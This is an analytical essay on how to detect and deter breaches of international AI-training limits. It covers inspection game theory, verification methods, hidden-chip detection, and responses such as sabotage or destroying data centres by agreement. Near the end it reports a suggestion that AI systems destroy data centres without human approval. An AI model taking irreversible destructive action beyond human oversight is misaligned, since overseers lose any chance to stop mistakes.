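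Inspectors can reduce this problem by holding visits back. Suppose they have one visit a year, and the government would lose as much by getting caught as it would gain from a successful violation. By von Stengel's formula, the inspectors' best plan is to visit in December with probability 2/13 and in each other month with probability 1/13. Even then, there is an 11-in-13 chance that the visit comes before December, leaving the government at least one month to cheat without being inspected. A fixed quota therefore delays cheating but doesn't rule it out if the government can count the visits. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall inspection frequency and use a public randomising device. If every month brought a one-in-three chance of a visit, regardless of earlier visits, the government would never have a month in which it knew it could cheat safely.

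### Announcing the odds

Random inspections alone may not eliminate cheating when they burden the inspector. If the other party always complied, the inspector would be tempted to stop inspecting, and cheating would become attractive again. In the simplest version of the game, the only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably. The inspector checks just often enough to make the other party indifferent between complying and cheating, and the other party cheats just often enough to make the checks worthwhile.

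*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) changes the game by letting the inspector announce the probability of an inspection in advance. The other party has already promised to comply, so it can't openly threaten to cheat in response. Once the inspector commits to the threshold probability, or slightly more, the other party gains nothing by cheating and complies.

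Von Stengel shows that in Dresher's game, an inspector that can commit to inspection probabilities chooses the same ones it would use without commitment. The inspected party's average payoff stays the same, but it now complies as long as any inspections remain, so only the inspector benefits from the commitment.

The inspector announces how likely an inspection is, but not when it will happen. Von Stengel imagines using a roulette wheel, or another device whose odds the other side can verify, to decide each time whether to inspect. The commitment has to be binding, because cutting the inspection budget looks like an easy way to save money when nobody seems to be cheating. Two governments could bind themselves by writing the frequency and funding of inspections into the agreement.

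### What nuclear inspectors aim for

The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary gives two standard detection probabilities for checks on declared nuclear material, 90% for "high" and 20% for "low". Gan's 32% falls between them.

The IAEA also set goals for how quickly it should detect diversion. In 2001 the goal was one month for roughly a bomb's worth of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if that material was still inside used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched and natural uranium. The IAEA could relax these goals for a state it had found to have no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

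The deadlines differ because some materials take much longer to turn into a weapon. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA estimates that a state could make finished metal parts in 7 to 10 days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, in one to three months from used fuel, and in three to 12 months from low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else, and they leave out transport and final assembly. Even so, the shortest is well below the 2001 deadline of one month, so inspectors could meet that deadline and still arrive after the state had made the parts.

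The IAEA now sets separate performance targets for each state, after analysing how that state could obtain material for a bomb. It calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects better detection to deter more. The 90% and 20% figures are therefore planning standards and don't show how much detection it takes to deter a particular government.

Avenhaus models the value of catching a violation early. In this model, a state gains steadily from a violation until inspectors find it, and a thorough year-end inspection always finds it. If that is the only inspection, the penalty must exceed a full year's gain to deter the violation. Adding one well-timed inspection that never misses a violation halves the necessary penalty. If the added inspection misses half of all violations but raises no false alarms, it reduces the necessary penalty by a third.

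### From a probability to a monthly rate

Gan's Proposition 4 combines the deterrence threshold with the response window. Suppose monitoring turns up proof of a secret programme at a constant average rate of m findings a month, and the window lasts w months. Divide the window into n short intervals. The chance of finding nothing in one interval is about 1 − mw/n, so the chance of finding nothing in any of them is (1 − mw/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−mw). Therefore:

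detection probability = 1 − exp(−mw)

Setting this equal to the deterrence threshold and solving for m gives the lowest rate that deters:

m = (1/w) × ln[(T − P) / (C − P)]

In the baseline, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. With a window of 12 months, deterrence needs 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding is 31 months, but the chance of a finding within the window is still 32%. Halving the window would double the necessary rate.

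Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, and that governments value early and late payoffs equally. A government that gave less weight to the future would worry less about getting caught late in the window, so deterring it would take more monitoring.

Monitoring also lowers each government's payoff, by an amount Gan sets at 27 times m. Neither will accept a reduction larger than its gain from joining, which is C − R, or 1.5, so the highest rate they will accept is 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month. Deterrence needs only 0.032, so an agreement is possible. At 0.032, monitoring lowers each government's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, compared with 1.0 in an open race.

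Proposition 4 gives the general rule that governments can sustain an agreement if the lowest rate that deters both of them is no higher than the highest rate that both will pay for. Compliance is then possible but not guaranteed, because each government would still cheat if it expected the other to. The result is also sensitive to the cost of monitoring, and Gan's figure of 27 is only illustrative. At twice that cost, the governments would pay for at most 0.028 findings a month, and no agreement could work.

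### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

At the 32% threshold, an attempted breakout still succeeds 68% of the time. The threshold protects the rival only because it should deter the attempt. A leader who overestimates how well the programme is hidden, or who expects a war, may try anyway. With a 10% chance of such an attempt, the overall chance of a successful breakout would be 6.8%.

Preventing a breakout takes much more monitoring. To keep the chance of success at or below some level β, inspectors need:

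m ≥ ln(1/β) / w

Limiting a breakout's chance of success over 12 months to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence. At Gan's price, that much monitoring would cost each government 5.2, more than the 1.5 it gains by joining. The most monitoring the two governments would pay for would detect a breakout 49% of the time.

The prevention formula doesn't include the payoffs, so governments that adopt this standard need to estimate only the window, not how much a rival wants to win. A longer window lowers the rate of findings that prevention requires. At 0.032 findings a month, inspectors would have a 90% chance of detecting a breakout that took six years.

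### The detection rates in the example

In the invented example, suppose C is 2.5 and P is 1.0 under every agreement. T is 3.2 under a compute cap and rises to 4.0 under a training ban, where the rival has halted. The ban's threshold is then 1.5/3.0 = 50%, compared with 32% for the cap.

The table uses the breakout times calculated earlier as the response windows, which assumes that the rival can respond immediately. For cases where a country keeps its other chips, the table also assumes that the violator disguises forbidden training as permitted work, because a breakout that the government announces needs no detection.

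| Agreement | Window | Threshold | Findings a month to deter | Findings a month for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, other chips kept | 12 months | 50% | 0.058 | 0.19 |
| Ban, other chips removed | 170 months | 50% | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| Cap, other chips kept, at the start | 12 months | 32% | 0.032 | 0.19 |
| Cap, other chips kept, after two years | 4.4 months | 32% | 0.087 | 0.52 |
| Cap, other chips removed, after two years | 13.6 months | 32% | 0.028 | 0.17 |

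Removing the chips affects the detection rate needed for deterrence far more than the choice between a ban and a cap. A ban that leaves the chips in place needs 14 times the detection rate of one that removes them. With the chips removed, an average of one detection every 20 years would be enough to deter cheating.

If both agreements leave the chips in place, the cap is easier to enforce at first because cheating is less tempting. But lawful progress keeps shortening the cap's window, and after about 17 months it needs a higher detection rate than the ban. By the end of the second year, the cap needs a rate 50% higher than the ban's, well above the 0.056 that governments would pay for at Gan's price. The ban needs 0.058, which slightly cheaper monitoring would make affordable.

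A delay in responding raises the necessary detection rate most where the window is short. If the rival needed three months to act on a finding, the cap's window after two years would shrink from 4.4 months to 1.4, and the necessary rate would triple to 0.27. The rate for the ban without chips would hardly change.

The 0.004 figure depends heavily on assuming that each of the 170 months brings a fresh chance of discovery. A programme that has escaped notice for a year may be somewhere inspectors never look. If inspectors had no way to find 40% of possible programmes, they would have to detect 83% of the others to reach the 50% threshold, which takes a monthly detection rate of 0.011, still a low rate. If more than half of possible programmes were impossible to find, no amount of monitoring would reach the threshold.

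### What compliance and punishment are worth

The threshold also depends on C and P. The table varies them one at a time from Gan's baseline and keeps T at 3.2.

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None (C = 2.5, P = 1.0) | 32% |
| Compliance worth more (C = 2.8) | 18% |
| Compliance worth less (C = 2.2) | 45% |
| Harsher result of getting caught (P = 0) | 22% |
| Milder result of getting caught (P = 2.0) | 58% |
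| Getting caught no worse than complying (P = 2.5) | 100% |

Close to the baseline, raising the payoff from compliance (C) by 0.1 lowers the detection threshold by 4.5 percentage points, while cutting a caught cheater's payoff (P) by 0.1 lowers it by only 1.4. Making compliance more rewarding therefore lowers the threshold about three times as much as an equal increase in punishment. It also increases how much governments will pay for monitoring. But if a caught cheater does better than a government that complies, no inspection system can deter cheating.

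The cap's lower threshold in the example assumes that compliance is worth as much under a cap as under a ban. In the earlier illustration, C fell to 2.15 under a cap if the permitted models brought no extra benefits. The cap's threshold would then be 48%, almost the same as the ban's. After two years, the cap would need 0.15 findings a month to deter a breakout with the chips in place.

### False alarms and uncertain payoffs

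Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, treat inspection as an extension of statistical testing. A test can go wrong by missing a violation or by reporting one that never happened. False reports weaken deterrence because they make complying less attractive. If a complying government has a probability α of suffering a false alarm that costs it F, Avenhaus's condition for deterrence becomes:

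p ≥ (T − C + αF) / (T − P)

Gan leaves out false findings, but they are easy to add to the baseline. In the worst case, a false finding ends the agreement and starts a race, so F is 1.5. A 5% chance of a false finding, the most the IAEA usually accepted in its statistical tests in 2001, would raise the threshold from 32% to 35%. A 20% chance would raise it to 45%.

False alarms also reduce the benefit of joining, so governments will pay for less monitoring even though they need more. With Gan's costs and a 12-month window, no rate would be both sufficient and affordable if the chance of a false alarm exceeded about 16%. A good procedure for resolving disputes would mostly solve this problem. If an inquiry could clear the accused government at a cost of only 0.1, even a 20% chance of a false alarm would raise the threshold by less than one percentage point.

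More sensitive tests usually catch more violations but raise more false alarms. In the worst case, where every false alarm ends the agreement, a more sensitive test strengthens deterrence only if it adds at least 0.68 percentage points of detection for each percentage point of false alarms it adds. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector does best by announcing a test just sensitive enough to deter, because a more sensitive one would only add false alarms.

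Nobody can measure T directly, and planning for its average value can fail badly. Suppose a government's T is equally likely to be 3.2 or 4.0. The average, 3.6, gives a detection threshold of 42%. That would deter the government if its T is 3.2 but not if it is 4.0, which requires 50%. The government would therefore have a 50% chance of attempting a breakout, and an attempt would have a 58% chance of succeeding, so the overall chance of a successful breakout would be 29%. Raising detection from 42% to 50% would deter the government at either value of T.

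The agreement therefore needs a detection probability high enough to deter the most ambitious government it might face. That may be impossible if a government values victory enough. Even a 90% chance of getting caught would only just deter a government with a T of 16.

Deterrence depends on the detection probability a government believes it faces. In Gan's baseline, a government that thinks inspectors would catch only a quarter of violations will cheat, even if they would actually catch half. Publishing the frequency of inspections helps correct this misperception, but publishing everything else the inspectors rely on, such as informants or intercepted messages, would show the government what to avoid.

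## Judge what detection is achievable under each limit

In the invented example, a compute cap needs a 32% chance of detecting a breach in time, and a training ban needs 50%. Nobody knows what inspectors would achieve in practice, because no two governments have tried to check such an agreement. Studies published since mid-2025 suggest which tasks would be hardest. For a strict limit, the hardest is probably finding undeclared chips.

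### What inspectors would have to establish

A ban that also requires the chips to be switched off is the simplest to check, because any large AI cluster that is running breaks the rules, whatever it is used for. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared chips stay off and search for undeclared ones.

If a ban lets companies keep their chips to serve customers, inspectors also have to tell training from inference inside lawfully operating data centres. The two can look alike because in reinforcement learning, for instance, a model spends much of its training producing answers, which is also what it does for customers.

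A compute cap allows some training, so inspectors have to measure how large each run is and determine whether several small runs are parts of one large one.

| Limit | Find hidden chips | Tell training from other work | Measure lawful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, chips switched off or removed | Yes | No | No |
| Ban, chips kept for customers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cap on training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
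| Cap on the number of chips | Yes | No | No |

A training ban that leaves the chips in place therefore removes only one of the inspectors' tasks, measuring the size of training runs. The MIRI draft permits small runs, so inspectors would still have to measure them, though they would have far less training to examine than under a high cap.

A cap on the number of chips a country may own is easy to check. As Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, what the chips are doing doesn't matter, so inspectors only have to make sure that the owners have declared them all.

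### The weakest check sets the odds

A government that wants to cheat will choose the breach that inspectors are least likely to find. Baker and colleagues conclude that the detection probability of the whole system is roughly that of its weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch 80% of forbidden training in declared data centres but only 30% of training on hidden chips. The government would use hidden chips, and the agreement would fall just short of the 32% detection probability it needs under the cap, even if inspectors raised the 80% to 95%.

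A second method of finding hidden chips, if it also had a 30% chance of success and was independent of the first, would raise the chance that at least one succeeds to 51%, which is enough even for the ban.

The rule is only approximate. The hardest breach to find may be too expensive or slow to be worth attempting, and a government could combine small breaches of several kinds. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for such combinations, for example by setting each check's threshold at half the amount that matters.

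### Six layers, most of them unfinished

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each is a set of methods that could in principle check a whole agreement by itself, so the others can compensate if one is weak.

One layer relies on security features inside the AI chips that would record the chips' work. This would give inspectors the clearest view, but researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features in leading companies' products. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The world now has about 20 million advanced AI chips.

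Two other layers use separate devices that governments could add to existing chips. Network taps would record a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure things like power use. Inspectors would compare the readings with what the owner had declared. They couldn't read the amount of computation directly from a power meter, because a chip may achieve anything from less than 1% to about 90% of its peak speed, depending on the task and the software. Baker and colleagues therefore think these devices best suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error.

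The remaining layers depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and ordinary espionage. Governments could start using these almost immediately. Large AI projects have involved many people who might talk. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors. But a cheating government might find enough loyal staff for a smaller project, and it will need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the research.

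In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues also think that evidence from staff is too unreliable to support an agreement alone. They judge that governments could not yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They think the separate devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, whereas new security features inside chips would take years to spread.

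If the five years began now, they would end in late 2031. According to the September 2026 proposal on breakout times, AI was only one to two years from fully automating its own research, so a cap that depended on the finished system could come too late. A ban could start sooner if it required operators to switch off whatever inspectors couldn't yet monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from one point. A shutdown would be very disruptive, since customers would lose the AI that ran there.

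The optimistic findings also apply mainly to high limits. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. At the speed assumed earlier, two thousand H100s would perform about 10^25 operations in two months, ten times the MIRI draft's upper limit for a training run. A system that reliably caught work that large could still miss many runs that the draft forbids.

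### How small a hidden data centre could be

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that most of the suggested measures deal with declared chips. They expect inspectors to be able to keep control of those chips, and of new ones because few companies can make them. They expect the search for existing undeclared chips to fail first as the limit gets stricter.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that inspectors could find most data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. Such a facility draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, so it shows up in satellite images. Smaller data centres look much more like ordinary commercial buildings. They could not rule out that a government could hide a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one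 would be difficult to conceal.

The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because, as Koopmanschap and Barten warn, it rests on a single analysis, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The actual detection limit could therefore be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than outside researchers.

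The agreement's compute limit determines whether it is enough to detect data centres of 10,000 chips or more. A hidden data centre with 10,000 chips could reach the MIRI draft's limit in about a day, but it would need more than three years for one training run at Aguirre's cap. Enforcement could therefore rely heavily on satellites under a high cap, but under a limit as low as MIRI's it has to rely on chip tracking and reports from people who know about the breach.

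### MIRI's memory limit

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a memory limit to the draft's registration rule, which had counted only computing power. Owners would also have to register a cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s, even if its chips are slower.

The new rule is meant to make it harder to split a forbidden training run across many unregistered clusters. MIRI estimates that it nearly doubles the cost of doing this for a leading model and requires five times as many clusters. The violator would need tens of thousands of clusters and technicians to visit each one. Inspectors would also be tracking most of the world's chips and could demand to see suspicious sites, so MIRI considers it highly unlikely that the operation would stay secret.

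Each additional site adds another chance of discovery. Suppose each site had a 0.1% chance of exposure in a year, independent of the others. The chance that at least one would be exposed that year is 63% for a network of 1,000 sites and 99% for a network of 5,000. The real chances would not be independent, since the same precautions would protect every site. Inspectors who found one small cluster also might not realise that it belonged to a network. MIRI's own figures come from a simulation that extends published experiments to a scale nobody has tried.

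Companies might also split a large job among several cloud providers. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that regulators could probably detect this if providers keep records of large jobs, know who their customers are and share the information. Those conditions are reasonable when a government is regulating its own companies, but much less so when the government is the violator and the providers work for it.

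Seferis and Fist also consider detection good enough if it forces a violator to spend at least three years training a model, because the rest of the industry would have advanced by then. This reasoning works under a rising cap, but a ban stops the rest of the industry from advancing, so a model that took three years to train could still put its owner ahead.

### Why more chips demand a more exact count

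The same percentage margin of error leaves room for more hidden chips as the total number of chips grows. To rule out 100,000 hidden chips, inspectors have to account for 99.5% of the chips if there are 20 million, and 99.95% if there are 200 million.

Outsiders are far from that today. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the data centres that house only 15% of the total. Much of the rest is probably traceable, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for. Inspectors with access to company records would do better, but meeting Plan A's target of tracing 98.5% of existing chips would still leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million untraced.

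Future growth in the stock of chips needn't make that number much worse, because inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. But a larger stock does make it harder to check how owners use their declared chips. In the invented example, a country has 100 units of compute, and its rival has halted under a ban. Diverting 0.5 units to secret training gains the country 0.71 points a month, so to rule out that gain, inspectors would have to account for 99.5% of the computation in its data centres. Under the cap of 10 units for research, the same gain requires diverting about 5 units, so accounting for 95% would be enough.

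| Agreement | Secret compute that gains 0.71 points a month | Declared compute | Share inspectors must account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, other chips removed | 0.5 units | None | No declared work to check |
| Ban, other chips kept | 0.5 units | 100 units | 99.5% |
| Cap of 10 units for research | 5 units | 100 units | 95% |
| Same cap, ten times as many chips | 5 units | 1,000 units | 99.5% |

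If research speed grows with the square root of compute, inspectors can make an error ten times as large under the cap as under the ban that lets the country keep its chips. But if the country's stock of chips then grows tenfold, inspectors have to be as exact under the cap as under the ban. Raising the research cap tenfold as well would restore only part of the advantage, because the same gain would then take about 15 units and inspectors would have to account for 98.5% of the stock.

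### When inspection exposes too much

Inspectors who look closely enough to find a breach may also learn things that would help their own government win a war or a race. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, inspection has to be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. If a ban needed a 50% chance of detection and the most inspection a government could safely allow gave 40%, there would be no ban, even though both sides would be better off with one.

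Without this problem, an agreement is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because inspectors could watch closely enough to notice any cheating immediately. The cheater would then have no better a head start than if there had been no agreement, and by complying, both sides would avoid the cost of an arms race. Real agreements are harder to reach than in the model, which assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms and that inspections cost almost nothing.

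Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several historical negotiations. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, with help from CIA officers who had joined earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was still hiding something, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

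Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Those limits would have needed inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had.

In the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union got around the difficulty by settling on limited inspections rather than inspections anywhere and at any time. These included a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

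Something similar might work for AI. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard. A developer's chips or network equipment would produce a short code for each piece of data they handled. The code wouldn't reveal the data, but it would later prove that the developer had handed over the same data. The neutral data centre would then run the agreed tests, and the inspectors would see only the results, which might show no more than whether the developer had complied.

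The amount of sensitive information an inspection exposes also depends on the limit. Checking a cap on the number of chips, or a ban that switches them off, exposes relatively little, because the location of a data centre is less sensitive than the code and model weights inside it. Checking a cap on training requires inspectors to examine the work that developers most want to keep secret. A training cap may therefore be harder to accept than a ban, even if it needs a lower detection probability, unless the neutral data centre or something like it works.

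### Open and closed states

Critics of AI agreements often argue that China's government, which controls the press and the courts, could hide a breach more easily than the United States could. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect that China would sign limits on AI intending to break them, and that American law would make American companies comply. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War.

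Iraq is better evidence that closed states can hide things. It concealed much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and most of its biological weapons programme for years afterwards. Foreign governments learned the rest only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Coe and Vaynman also point out that a free press and private ownership make much information public before any inspection.

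The Versailles example instead points to a weakness in the response to violations. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the other parties knew about Germany's violations and failed to act. While Allied inspectors were working in Germany, even the French, who wanted strict controls, accepted that German compliance could be verified.

Open states don't reveal everything either. Britain and the United States both resisted inspections to protect military secrets. Epoch AI couldn't trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company, and it attributes only 1.12 million of those to China. Many of the others are presumably in countries with a free press, where press reports evidently haven't revealed who owns them. China's low share doesn't show that it is more open, since it has fewer chips overall.

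A closed state also has more to lose from honest inspection, because inspectors would learn more that isn't already public. China's refusal to admit inspectors would therefore be weaker evidence of cheating than the same refusal from the United States. Iraq's case shows how badly a rival can misread such a refusal.

Some measures would reduce the difference. Satellites can observe a country without its permission. Baker and colleagues suggest that each government should regularly send AI staff to a building that the inspectors control, where the staff could talk in private. Because everyone would go, a visit wouldn't identify a whistleblower, though staff who feared for their families might still say nothing.

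If a difference in detection rates remained, the agreement would need stricter inspection of the more closed country. With Gan's payoffs, inspections that caught half of breaches in the United States but a quarter in China would deter only the American government.

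## Check that a detected breach would be answered

A government that expects its rival to do nothing about a breach has little reason to fear getting caught, so even timely detection may not deter it. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the American arms-control agency, raised this problem in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) and in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" Diplomats were then debating how to detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé wanted them to study what a violator might do to escape punishment as well.

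Iklé feared that many violators would escape punishment. The injured country might care more about other policies than about punishing a violation it could no longer undo, and international attention would soon shift elsewhere. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, adds that allies have to believe the evidence. The Reagan administration failed to convince many of them that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. Evidence of forbidden AI training might be even harder to present, since it could consist of technical records or an informant's word.

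The deterrence threshold calculated earlier assumes that the rival always answers a finding in time. Suppose it does so only with probability q. A cheater then gets P only if inspectors catch it and the rival responds, and T otherwise. Complying pays at least as much if:

p × q ≥ (T − C) / (T − P)

In Gan's baseline, the right-hand side is 32%. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the government must expect a response to at least 64% of findings. If it expects a response to only 30% of them, even perfect inspections won't deter it.

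The response also has to harm the cheater. Iklé doubted that restoring the military position that would have existed without the agreement would be enough, because a cheater could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula, such a response makes P equal to R, the value of an open race. That deters a government that values the agreement much more than a race, as in Gan's baseline, where C is 2.5 and R is 1.0. If C were only 1.2, the threshold would be 91%.

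Iklé therefore preferred responses that would leave the cheater worse off than if it had never signed, such as a large military build-up. But the injured country would also have to spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms race, so a cheater might doubt that its rival would respond this way.

### Restarting development

The most obvious response to secret training is to resume training. The injured government then gets R instead of S, the value of staying behind. Gan's Proposition 3 gives the condition for R to be larger. With the earlier payoff formula written out for both, restarting is better if:

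(1 − race risk) × (survival + share of control) − development cost > (1 − lone risk) × survival − cost of pausing

The race risk is the chance of catastrophe when both sides advance, and the lone risk is the chance when only the cheater does. Moving the survival terms and costs to the right gives:

(1 − race risk) × share of control > extra cost of development + (race risk − lone risk) × survival

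In the baseline, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the government restarts. If the other numbers stay the same, it restarts as long as the race risk is below 53%, and above that it prefers to be left behind.

Gan also tries a harsher case, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leader would then keep waiting even after it discovered a breakout. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. But by month 10.4, growing computing power has made a breakout so fast that the governments would no longer pay for the monitoring they need. The agreement therefore has no protection for the first six months and can hold for only about four months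 after that.

If a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat to answer a breach is credible from the first day, but the agreement is worth less to both governments. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, they almost immediately stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring.

The threat to restart is least convincing when it comes from the governments that most want a halt. A leader who has told the public that a race would probably kill everyone can't easily threaten to start one. A less fearful rival could take advantage of this, even if both governments prefer the agreement to an open race.

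### Sabotaging the cheater's programme

A government that is too frightened to race could attack the cheater's programme instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would do this even without an agreement. If one state seemed close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would dominate them or lose control of the system. They would try to disable the project before either happened, starting with spying and cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres if necessary. Each state would expect this and hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

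AI deterrence relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, rather than on retaliating after an attack, as nuclear deterrence does. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) conclude in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat can work even if nobody can tell who sabotaged the project.

They also answer an objection from researchers at RAND, who argue that a state might as well try, because it loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals sabotage it. This resembles Iklé's worry about merely restoring the old position. In Gan's baseline, a government that develops AI spends 0.6 more than one that pauses. If it spent all of that on a secret programme, the rival destroyed the programme, and the agreement then continued, the cheater would end up with 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9. The deterrence threshold would be 54%, compared with 32% if the rival restarted, so sabotage alone would deter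 less than a race would.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that repeated, escalating sabotage would still slow the project and raise its costs. A state that protected its data centres against attack would have less to spend on research, and would also reveal how determined it was. This is a reasonable argument that sabotage could delay a breakout, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would prevent an attempt.

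Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. A state can advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. An agreement with a FLOP limit would help by defining a violation in advance, but rivals would still have to detect the violation. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), AI projects would need enough security to keep out terrorists and criminals, but not so much that rival governments couldn't monitor and sabotage them.

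Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the attacks would work, since a state could rebuild its data centres, put them underground or spread the work over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too large and produce too much heat to bury easily. Their answer is weaker for a covert programme under an agreement, which might have less than 1% of a normal programme's chips. Inspectors might also learn from an informant that a programme exists but not where it is.

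Even a government that could destroy the programme might be afraid to try. In 2018, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. An agreement could make an attack less provocative by allowing it in advance, as the MIRI draft does as a last resort, but a nuclear-armed cheater might retaliate anyway. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the threat deters only if the people who matter already know about it and believe it.

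In a separate analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney considers an American project that China wants to stop. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay the project by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The probability of all three is about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses about a world without an agreement. Clear limits and inspections should raise the second figure, but they would do less to reduce the fear of war.

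Governments may also make sabotage harder for other reasons. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a more resilient AI industry to discourage conflict. Such an industry would presumably be harder to disable if its government cheated.

### Destroying data centres by agreement

Plan A tries to make the response easier by settling it beforehand. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If one country cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips elsewhere, in roughly the same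 proportions as before the deal.

One of the planners expects that a country would wreck its own data centres as it withdrew, to keep the other side from seizing them, so nobody would have to bomb them. A country would be more likely to fight for data centres on its own territory, and might keep them.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a sympathetic critique from July 2026, questions whether this part of the plan would work. Plan A allows the stock of chips to grow so much that a breakout in the 2030s might take only days or weeks. If inspectors needed several days to notice, the cheater might already have finished. Even if they noticed halfway through, the cheater could copy its new model and methods to another site before it lost the data centres.

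Destroying the data centres might also take too long. A cheater could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupt the rival's forces and fly in troops to defend the sites. Forethought suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres. If a third power such as Europe caught up and placed some of its data centres near the United States and others near China, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy the ones near China, and China might side with Europe instead.

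Forethought worries most that the victim would decide not to destroy anything. The fear of retaliation that discourages a nuclear attack would here discourage the punishment, because the cheater would destroy the victim's data centres in return. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. By then, the exchange could destroy most of both countries' physical economies.

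Retaliating might leave the victim further behind. In Forethought's figures for 2040, China has more than half as much compute as the United States but only a tenth as much in reserve. If the United States cheated and both sides destroyed all compute outside the reserves, China would have a worse chance in the race that followed.

Gan's payoffs allow an estimate of how much a victim would sacrifice. Suppose destruction put the two countries back on an equal footing, so that the victim got C minus its losses. It would prefer destruction to a race if those losses were below C − R, or 1.5. If the race risk rose to 80%, a race would be worth less than staying behind, so the victim would accept losses of up to C − S, or 1.9. Fear of catastrophe therefore makes destruction more credible but a restart less credible. If the cheater had already copied its new model, however, the countries wouldn't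 be on an equal footing, and the victim would accept smaller losses.

Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but nobody could stop a mistake. If a false alarm lowered each government's payoff by 10 in Gan's units, a 15% chance of one would cancel the 1.5 gain from joining.

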